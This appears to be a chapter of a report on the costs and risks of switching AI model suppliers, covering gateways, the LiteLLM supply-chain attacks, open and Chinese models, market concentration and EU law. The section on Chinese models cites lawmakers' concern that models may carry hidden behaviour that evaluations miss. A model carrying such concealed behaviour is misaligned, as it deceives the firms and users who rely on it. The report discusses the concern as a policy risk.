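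A more expensive fault produced no error messages. In July, two versions of LiteLLM moved some of the instructions in Claude Code's requests to a different place before passing the requests to Amazon Bedrock. The prompts no longer matched the cache, so Amazon's servers could not reuse most of the stored text. Customers who reported the problem saw the share of text read from the cache fall from about 90 percent to between 25 and 45 percent, and their daily spending doubled or tripled. The answers were still correct, so a quality test would have missed the fault, which is why it helps to compare bills as well as answers after switching supplier or gateway.

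Stored state is harder to move than text. OpenAI encrypts the hidden reasoning that its Responses API keeps and ties it to the organisation whose key created it, so a customer can't move it even between its own accounts. Some firms spread requests over several OpenAI or Azure accounts, and in February their follow-up requests failed whenever LiteLLM sent them to a different account.

Most of this work costs about the same however much the firm spends on tokens. Suppose rewording the prompts, rerunning the tests and getting the new supplier approved takes an engineer two months and costs $30,000. A firm that cuts its bill from $10,000 to $6,000 a month recovers the money in seven and a half months, by which time another model may be the better choice. A firm that cuts its bill from $100,000 to $60,000 a month recovers it in about three weeks. When a supplier retires a model, the developer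 has to redo the prompts and tests anyway, so that is the cheapest time to try a competitor.

Spending commitments make it harder for large buyers to switch providers. A firm that has committed to spend $1 million in a year and has used $600,000 loses the other $400,000 if it leaves. Until it uses up that money, additional tokens are in effect free, so no competitor can beat the price. A commitment to a cloud platform restricts the firm less, because platforms such as Amazon's sell models from several companies.

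Switching models is easy for a single call that sorts an email, but a product with thousands of users also has stored conversations and tests to deal with. Some commentators see few barriers to switching. Dubach, in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, calls custom fine-tuned models the one meaningful source of lock-in and thinks that customers otherwise buy on price. Lisk (2026) studied switching within OpenRouter, where technical friction is low, and warned that falling prices alone do not make models interchangeable.

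### How a gateway routes a call

Developers can get some of this flexibility ready-made. A firm can run gateway software such as LiteLLM on its own servers, with its own keys for each supplier. Or it can open one account with an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which pays the suppliers and bills the firm.

When OpenRouter receives a request, it finds the providers that offer the requested model and drops any that don't meet the developer's privacy settings. It ranks the others by price and performance. Developers can add a suffix to the model's name to ask for the cheapest provider, the fastest, or the one that handles tools most reliably. If the first provider returns an error, OpenRouter sends the request to the next one, and the user notices at most a delay. Developers can also name a different model to use if every provider fails.

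If two providers each work 99.5 percent of the time and fail independently, both are down at once for about one minute in a 30-day month. A developer who relies on only one of them loses service for 3.6 hours.

A fallback loses the cache, as does changing models partway through a job. In the 40-call agent job on Claude Opus 5.5, a fallback on the last call raises that call's cost from about 4 cents to 69 cents. Strict privacy settings also leave fewer providers to fall back on, and if none qualifies, the request fails. A fallback to a different model needs the same tests as any other switch, because some users will get that model's answers.

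OpenRouter charges the same prices per token as the providers and earns its money from a fee on credits, which are customers' prepaid balance. The fee has been 5.5 percent, with a minimum of 80 cents, since OpenRouter's *Simplifying Our Platform Fee* (2025). The minimum applies to purchases under about $14.50, so a customer who buys $10 of credits pays 8 percent. In 2025, customers who brought their own keys paid 5 percent of what their calls would have cost on OpenRouter. On the pay-as-you-go plan, the first $25,000 of usage a month is now free, and the 5 percent applies only above that. A firm with $40,000 of monthly usage would pay $2,200 in fees through credits and $750 with its own keys.

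OpenRouter's 5.5 percent fee is large for a product with thin margins. The firm described earlier, with 100 subscribers and a token bill of $1,860, had $140 left each month, and the fee would take $102 of it. If the firm used its own keys, it would pay no fee, but it would have to open an account with each supplier.

### When the intermediary fails

A gateway protects a developer from the failure of any one supplier, but all the traffic then depends on the gateway. On 17 and 19 February 2026, some OpenRouter customers got errors on every API endpoint, for 38 and then 35 minutes. OpenRouter (2026) traced both outages to a caching service that it bought from another company. For those customers, the 73 minutes alone cut the month's uptime to 99.8 percent. That is still better than a single supplier at 99.5 percent, but the calculation above gave only one minute of downtime.

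A gateway is also an attractive target for thieves because it holds the keys to all of a firm's model accounts. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. The versions were available for about 40 minutes. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they searched the computers they ran on for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, and sent what they found to the attackers. LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through a security scanner that it used when building its releases.

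Some victims of the LiteLLM attack had never chosen to use LiteLLM, which was installed automatically by another package they used. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. An AI wrote that summary, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

LiteLLM tightened its security but was attacked again on 21 October, when its own release system built, signed and published a version that stole credentials. Customers check signatures to confirm that software comes from its maker, and this signature was genuine. Firms that stayed on an older version were safe in both attacks, as were customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release in October. Waiting a few days before installing a new release would therefore have prevented both thefts. Spending caps on each key would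 have limited what the thieves could do with stolen keys.

Intermediaries can also change owners. In August 2026 the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter for more than $7 billion, months after investors had reportedly valued it at $1.3 billion, according to Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026). OpenRouter (2026), which was then processing more than 10 trillion tokens a day, promised to keep the same product and treat all models equally.

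OpenRouter's percentage fee gives it a mixed incentive, because it earns less whenever it sends a request to a cheaper model. So far it has accepted the lower earnings. Sacra's *OpenRouter pivoting to brokerage economics* estimates that its revenue per token fell by about 60 percent as customers moved easy and medium-difficulty work to cheap open models. Competition helps to discourage it from favoring expensive models. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* reports that Vercel, the data company Databricks and several others now offer model routing as a standard feature. A developer who has kept prompts, tests and conversation records outside the gateway can switch gateways much more easily than models.

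### Several models, but one favourite

Using several competing suppliers at once is called multi-homing, and the best data on it come from Microsoft Azure. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. But in June 2025 most of those firms sent more than 90 percent of their tokens to one model, while a substantial minority sent at least 15 percent to a second model.

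The researchers interpret this as firms experimenting with other models without relying on them, but the data could also have other explanations. A firm may choose a different model for each job and depend on all of them, even if one job uses most of its tokens. If its support agent uses a billion tokens a month and a weekly report written by another model uses 20 million, 98 percent of its tokens go to one model. A firm that switches models mid-month also looks like a multi-homer, although it never meant to keep both.

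More importantly, these figures count models, not suppliers. OpenAI's models were the only ones in wide use on Azure at the time, so a typical firm with two models was probably using two from OpenAI. That can save money, but it does not protect the firm if OpenAI suspends its account. The data would also miss any Claude use that firms bought through Amazon.

Outsiders cannot easily tell loyalty from lock-in. Customers who moved from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 instead of another company's model may have preferred Claude or had prompts that worked only with Claude. Shifts in usage on OpenRouter are evidence against strong lock-in. The ten most-used models there in December 2025 had held only about 30 percent of usage in September, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in the year. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, also found that multi-homing was common among applications on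 OpenRouter. But developers choose OpenRouter partly because they want to switch, so their behavior is a poor guide to that of other developers.

More recently, Sacra has reported that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model does a task best. Few firms publish their usage, so it isn't clear how many can move their main product and how many move only minor tasks.

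A firm can protect itself against losing its main model by keeping a tested backup, without splitting its traffic evenly. Suppose the loss would cost $5,000 a day, and the backup would restore service in one day instead of 21. If there is a 5 percent chance of this in any year, the backup is worth 0.05 × 20 × $5,000, or $5,000 a year. That would pay for a few days of an engineer's time to keep the tests current, but not for two complete versions of the product.

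### The open-model discount

Open-weight models can reduce a developer's dependence on any one provider, because many providers sell the same model and the developer can also run it directly. They are much cheaper too. Demirer and colleagues compared the input-token prices of 152 models, holding constant their test scores, context length and whether they could reason. Open models cost 85 to 91 percent less, depending on what else the researchers controlled for. The version they published in 2026 still puts the discount at about 90 percent.

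In 2025 most buyers still paid the higher price for closed models. Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December, after xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap closed model for programmers. whoisnnamdi notes in *Tokens Aren't Fungible* that OpenRouter had described a share of about 30 percent as an "equilibrium". By the week of 23 November 2026 the share had reached 78 percent.

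Spending has moved much less than token use. If closed models took 74 percent of the money that week, in line with the earlier figure of nearly three-quarters, they processed 22 percent of the tokens for it, while open models processed 78 percent for the remaining 26 percent of the money. On those figures, the average open-model token cost about a tenth as much as the average closed-model token. This happens to match the 90 percent discount, but it doesn't compare models of equal quality.

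Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for the low share of open models in 2025. Test scores may miss differences that matter to buyers, or buyers may value open models less because of weaker brands, privacy worries or poorer customer support. Distrust looks like the smaller factor, because Chinese companies make many of the popular open models and the share jumped in 2026 even though American politicians became more suspicious of them. OpenRouter's explanation, the growth of agents, fits better, because agents use models so heavily that a 90 percent discount is worth an engineer's time. The open models also improved.

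The split in spending suggests that test scores miss something buyers value. Buyers who send most of their tokens to cheap models still pay about ten times as much per token for some of their work. Simple Model's *Not surprisingly, the cheap AI models are starting to win favor* cites an index on which the leading model is only 6 percent more capable than one at the 90th percentile. But a small gap on an index can become a large one in a long agent job, as in the 20-step repair described earlier.

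All these shares come from OpenRouter. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that it handles just under 1 percent of all model inference. The only outside check is rough, but open models' share of spending through Vercel's gateway, given earlier, is close to their share on OpenRouter.

### When running your own server pays

A developer can also rent a server and run an open model without paying for tokens at all. The server from the earlier serving-cost example rents for $20 an hour, or $14,600 a month, and can write up to 13.1 billion tokens a month. It beats an API once the developer uses more than this share of its capacity:

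break-even use = monthly server cost ÷ (API price per token × tokens the server can write in a month)

| API price per million output tokens | Tokens a month to break even | Share of the server's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 14.6 billion | 111 percent, so never |
| $2 | 7.3 billion | 56 percent |
| $5 | 2.9 billion | 22 percent |
| $20 | 0.7 billion | 6 percent |

Even at full use, a server produces tokens at $1.11 per million, so it can't beat a $1 API. Providers that charge so little must have cheaper servers or faster software, or be willing to lose money. The bottom row is the output price of Claude Opus 5.5. Self-hosting looks cheap next to it, but the comparison is fair only if the open model does the job as well as Opus.

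Breaking even at 22 percent of capacity still requires 2.9 billion tokens a month, or about 9.7 million help answers of 300 tokens each. If all the work arrives in ten hours a day on 22 working days, the server has to run at 74 percent of capacity throughout those hours to average 22 percent over the month.

The table also leaves out the cost of staff to run the server. Adding $5,000 a month for part of an engineer's time raises the break-even point against the $5 API to 30 percent. A second server, in case the first one fails, raises it to 52 percent of one server's capacity. Most developers who want an open model will therefore do better to buy access from a provider, which can fill its servers with other customers' work.

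Developers also have reasons besides price to run a model themselves. Nobody else can retire a copy on the developer's own server or change it without notice. Patient records never have to go to an outside AI company. An order like the one that suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would not disable the copy, although a government could still make using it illegal. A developer who fine-tunes open weights keeps the resulting model, whereas a model fine-tuned at OpenAI stays with OpenAI.

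### Chinese models in American products

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. The House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) found that such use is already widespread and hard to track. Their three case studies were Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory.

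Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One of Airbnb's assistants handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no accusation of law-breaking in the parts of the House report it reviewed.

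The chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later took years and cost taxpayers billions. The House Select Committee on China, which Moolenaar chairs, announced the *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) by charging that China wants American companies "addicted" to its models. The chairmen also argue that China publishes its models as a deliberate strategy, with state support, and has begun to profit from the resulting dependence. They say much of the models' apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models.

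The comparison with Huawei is weak for a firm like Airbnb. Removing network equipment means sending crews to thousands of sites, while replacing a model on a rented server means repeating the prompts, tests and approvals described above, plus new training if the model was customised. That could take months but is unlikely to cost billions. The comparison works better as a warning about future supply, because a company can keep the weights it has downloaded but, like Cursor with Composer, depends on Chinese creators to publish the next version.

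In a letter to Airbnb, reported in the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*, the chairmen warned that relying on Chinese technology could expose sensitive prompts. This risk is serious for anyone who sends data to a Chinese company's own API, but much smaller when the model runs on American servers. The inference provider Fireworks, for example, offers Kimi K3 from servers in the United States and keeps no customer data, according to Sacra.

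The warning that Chinese models censor and distort answers applies wherever the models run, because that behaviour is built into the weights. The same is true of the risk of hidden behaviour, which the chairmen say ordinary evaluations may not detect. Their case is strongest for coding agents that write software and hold passwords, since a hostile maker could do much more harm through one of these than through a support assistant that answers questions about refunds. Closed American models can also contain flaws that buyers can't inspect, though no foreign government has power over their makers.

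In July, the chairmen themselves acknowledged in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) that American firms may choose Chinese models for their capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation. In their report, they also concede that the United States has no open alternative that competes on price and performance.

For Airbnb, customisation may matter more than price. If each of its 80,000 daily exchanges used as many tokens as the help question priced earlier, the total would be about $960 a day on Claude Opus 5.5 and $24 on Claude Haiku 5.5. Real exchanges probably use several times as many tokens, and cheap closed models cost more when Airbnb made its choice, but the sums would still be small for a company of its size. Open weights let Airbnb train a model on its own support cases, while OpenAI is closing the product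 that let customers train its models on their own data.

The chairmen recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. A bill that Congress advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If the restrictions come before a good American open model is available, a contractor that spends $20,000 a month on a hosted Chinese model might have to move to closed models. At ten times the price per token, the same work would cost $200,000 a month.

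## Concentration and the rules that apply

A contractor that had to give up Chinese models would choose among a small group of American companies. The group's apparent size depends on whether one counts sellers, tokens or dollars.

### Three ways to count the same market

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. Four sellers with 25 percent each give 4 × 625 = 2,500. One seller with 70 percent and three with 10 percent each give 4,900 + 300 = 5,200, because squaring gives extra weight to the largest share. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same score.

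Du calculates that the concentration index for model inference fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to a change from about two equal-sized sellers to almost five. The whole fall came from OpenAI, whose share dropped from 65 to 34 percent, cutting its contribution from 4,225 points to 1,156. The other sellers' combined contribution rose from about 330 points to 930, as DeepSeek reached 13 percent.

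Du had no data on sales volumes and used "proxy-based" shares without naming the proxy, so the 34 percent could reflect revenue, tokens or some looser measure. Du also calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated" because it scores below 2,500, a cut-off from older US merger guidelines. The 2023 guidelines lowered it to 1,800, and by that standard the market would still be highly concentrated. Du therefore has weak support for concluding that the market is correcting itself and that antitrust action is less urgent.

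Surveys of spending, by contrast, suggest that the market is becoming more concentrated. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on companies' use of AI, puts Anthropic's share of company spending on model APIs at 55 percent, up from 40 percent a year earlier. OpenAI's share rose from 27 to 31 percent, and Google's fell from 21 to 9. Calculated from these three shares alone, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index rose from 2,770 to 4,067. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic. Its figures draw on a September survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers, according to the Chinese-language article *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026).

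A survey by another investor, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which owns shares in OpenAI, put OpenAI first instead, with about 56 percent of large companies' spending on models around the end of 2025. The sample was 100 chief information officers from the world's 2,000 largest companies, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Very large firms may buy differently, so the gap between the surveys doesn't prove that either investor favoured the company it had invested in, but neither survey is enough on its own.

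Market shares differ again when measured by customers instead of dollars. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey in which 162 companies named their main platform for building agents. Of these, 33 percent named OpenAI, 24 percent Google and 11 percent Anthropic.

| Source and measure | Period | Largest share | Index |
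|---|---|---|---|
| Du, unnamed proxy | Early 2023 | OpenAI, 65 percent | 4,558 |
| Du, unnamed proxy | Early 2026 | OpenAI, 34 percent | 2,086 |
| Menlo Ventures, API spending | 2025 | Anthropic, 40 percent | At least 2,770 |
| Menlo Ventures, API spending | September 2026 | Anthropic, 55 percent | At least 4,067 |
| a16z, large firms' model spending | Around the end of 2025 | OpenAI, 56 percent | At least 3,136 |
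| Marshall, main agent platform | August 2026 | OpenAI, 33 percent | At least 1,770 |

Even on a single platform, measured concentration depends on whether one counts tokens or dollars. Fortune (2026) reported that in August Anthropic had about 12 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending. That would add about 144 points to a concentration index based on tokens and about 2,500 to one based on spending. Spending is the better guide to a supplier's power because it shows where buyers accept high prices. Anthropic's accounts lend some support to Menlo's estimate. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion is about $68 billion a year, or 55 percent of the $122.7 billion that Menlo estimates companies pay the three largest labs. But some of Anthropic's revenue comes from consumers, so its true share of that total is lower.

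Menlo estimates that open-weight models account for 19 percent of the tokens American companies use and 4 percent of their spending on models. Both figures are far below the models' shares on OpenRouter, whose customers tend to shop around. 岳 reports that Moonshot's Kimi models account for 61 percent of the 4 percent. Moonshot has less market power than this share suggests, because other companies can host Kimi and compete with Moonshot on price.

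### Many new models, few closed ones

Entry looks rapid when measured by the number of models and providers. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the number of models on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651 during 2025, while the number of inference providers more than tripled to 90. These totals are cumulative, so they include models and providers that have since disappeared. OpenRouter's own count of providers rose from 78 at the start of its 2026 reporting year to 131 at the end.

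By December 2025, Demirer and colleagues had counted 85 model creators. Of these, 75 made open models and 10 made closed ones, and the number making closed models had not changed since April. The researchers attribute the limited competition at the top to the data, computing power and expertise needed to build a leading model. The hosting market is easier to enter, but new hosts concentrate on popular models. Late in 2025, 14 open models had at least ten providers each, while 137 had only one.

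The lead on OpenRouter changed hands often. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at 50 percent in early 2025, Google then passed it, reaching just over 40 percent by the middle of the year, and xAI took business from both after late August. None of the ten most-used models in December had existed in February. EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Google drew more spending than Anthropic on 30 November 2026, for the first time that year.

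The concentration index is high, but the lead is unstable. Changes in the lead are less helpful to a developer already tied to one closed model, because most closed models had a single provider.

### The clouds beneath the model companies

Three cloud companies invest in the leading independent labs, supply them and resell their models, and all three also make their own models. The table shows their ties to Anthropic, whose prospectus described them in unusual detail.

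| Cloud company | Investment in Anthropic | Least that Anthropic must spend on its cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Holds shares and an option to buy $10 billion more | $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | $18 billion so far, with its stake capped at 12 percent | $110.0 billion |
| Microsoft | Agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion | $44.9 billion |

The figures for the spending commitments come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), which reports that Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the computers, but only as the clouds deliver them. *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers the investments by Amazon and Google and reports that the Amazon commitment runs to April 2036. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the cap on Amazon's stake and reports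 that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets.

Cloud platforms also bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, compared with 11 percent in 2023. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about 58 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue. If a customer bought $100 of Claude through a cloud platform that keeps $20, and Anthropic bought all of its computing from the same cloud company, that company would receive about $78.

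The ordinary index treats Google and Anthropic as unrelated. If they merged, squaring their combined share would add 2 × 55 × 9 = 990 points to Menlo's figure. Under the 2023 guidelines, an increase of 100 points in a highly concentrated market makes a merger presumptively illegal. Google has only a minority stake, so the effect on competition is smaller than a merger's. But when a developer switches from Claude to Gemini because of a price rise, the business still goes to one of Anthropic's shareholders.

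### The Federal Trade Commission's study

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, used its power to demand company documents for a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The three partnerships had involved more than $20 billion of investment. The FTC's technology staff wrote the resulting report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which came out a year later.

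FTC staff found that the cloud companies had acquired shares and rights to part of the labs' revenue, along with varying rights to consultation, some control or exclusivity, according to the FTC's announcement. The labs had to spend much of the invested money on their investors' clouds. According to the report, the partnerships could make it harder for other AI companies to get computing power and engineers, raise the cost to a lab of switching clouds, and give the cloud companies technical and business information that their rivals lack.

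The staff made no judgement on whether anyone had broken the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman that same month, had dissented from part of the report. By August 2025, a law firm's review, Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), described the report's significance under the Trump administration as uncertain. Britain's competition authority decided between September 2024 and March 2025 that none of the three partnerships qualified for a merger investigation. In the Google search case, the US Justice Department dropped its request that the court make Google sell its AI investments in March 2025.

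Commercial pressure loosened the exclusivity instead, as OpenAI's arrival on Amazon's cloud showed. But the financial ties grew stronger. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $276.2 billion with the three clouds, more than thirteen times the $20 billion of investment that drew the FTC's attention.

### What the EU AI Act requires of a developer

The rules that affect developers most directly come from the European Union and cover any firm that sells an AI product there, wherever the firm is based. The AI Act distinguishes companies that provide general-purpose models from companies that build products on them. Since August 2025, it has required model providers to give product builders documentation of what a model can do, where it fails and how to integrate it, but it does not require providers to keep selling the model.

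A developer who only calls an API does not take on the model provider's duties, but one who modifies a model might. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the modifier becomes a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Du puts DeepSeek V3's training at 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the threshold for that model would be 1.1 × 10²⁴. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token. With 37 billion active weights, one pass over a million tokens of labelled emails therefore uses about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about one five-millionth of the threshold.

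Cursor may well be over the threshold. Its own training reportedly accounted for 85 percent of the computing behind Composer 2.5, which would be more than five times what Moonshot used to train the original model. If Composer counts as general-purpose, which is debatable for a specialised coding model, Cursor would have to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data it added. The guidelines limit these duties to the modification, so Cursor would not be responsible for Moonshot's data.

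Other duties depend on the product. Since August 2026, a firm whose chatbot talks to the public has had to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Much heavier duties apply to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. If a start-up builds a product that uses Claude to rank CVs, the start-up, not Anthropic, is the provider of a high-risk system and must manage its risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and assess the product before selling it.

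### Whether the EU Data Act covers model APIs

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of "data processing services" a right to move to a competitor. The provider may require no more than two months' notice. It then normally has 30 days to complete the move, and must give the customer at least another 30 days to retrieve data. Until 12 January 2027 the provider may charge what the switch costs it, and after that date it may not charge for the switch.

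The Act defines these services as on-demand access over a network to a shared, scalable pool of computing resources, and it covers ready-made software as well as rented servers. A model API fits that description fairly well because it gives customers metered use of shared machines. A provider could argue that it sells a model's answers and only uses the computers to produce them. It is more natural to read the definition as covering model APIs, particularly those that store a customer's files and conversations, but the wording is open to dispute.

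Even on that reading, the right is modest. A bare API call leaves little to export. A customer could ask for stored files, conversations and training examples, but the Act lets the provider hold back its own trade secrets, which would probably include the weights of a fine-tuned closed model. Only sellers of basic infrastructure have to help the customer get equivalent results from the new service, so the Act does nothing about the $30,000 of prompt changes, tests and approvals in the earlier example. A customer who breaks a fixed-term contract may still owe a penalty. The Act also does not help a developer whose supplier wants to end the relationship.

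### Refusing access and bundling

Competition law can sometimes force a company to supply a rival, but usually only if the company is dominant. EU courts treat a share above 50 percent, held for some time, as strong evidence of dominance. Anthropic has passed that mark by Menlo's figures, though only within the past year, but no company has by Du's. A regulator would make its own definition of the market, and might look only at models for coding agents.

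The most useful precedent for developers is a February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on Google's refusal to let an Italian app for finding electric-vehicle chargers run on Android Auto, its dashboard system. The court ruled that a dominant company can break the law by refusing access to a platform it built for other firms to use, even if the excluded app could survive without it. Security risks or technical impossibility can justify a refusal. A model API is also a platform for outside firms, so a dominant seller that cut off a competitor without such a reason would be vulnerable to a similar claim.

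American law offers developers less protection against a margin squeeze than EU law does. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that a rival cannot sue over a squeeze if the supplier has no antitrust duty to sell to it. The EU's court decided in 2011 that a squeeze can be an abuse of dominance by itself. A coding tool that loses $10 a user when it matches its supplier's retail price would therefore have a better case in Europe, if it could prove that the supplier was dominant.

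The current disputes over AI are about access to older platforms. Meta changed the terms of its WhatsApp interface for businesses to shut out general-purpose chatbots from January 2026, while keeping its own assistant in the app. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change, and the European Commission opened a case. Elon Musk's xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025 over ChatGPT's exclusive place in the iPhone's assistant. To settle a bundling case, Microsoft promised the Commission in September 2025 that it would sell its Office suites at a lower price without Teams, its chat and meetings program. Legal software firms that compete with a tool inside Word could cite that settlement, although it binds Microsoft only on Teams.

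### Proposals to change the EU rules

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending both EU laws. Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk products were originally due to start in August 2026. The proposal would delay them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated goods such as medical devices. The CV-ranking start-up should confirm which date is binding before it plans its launch.

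The Commission proposed lighter switching rules under the Data Act for contracts signed by 12 September 2025, where the provider is small or has largely tailored the service to one customer. A company with an older contract for a customised AI service could lose most of its new right to switch providers, though the ban on switching charges would remain.
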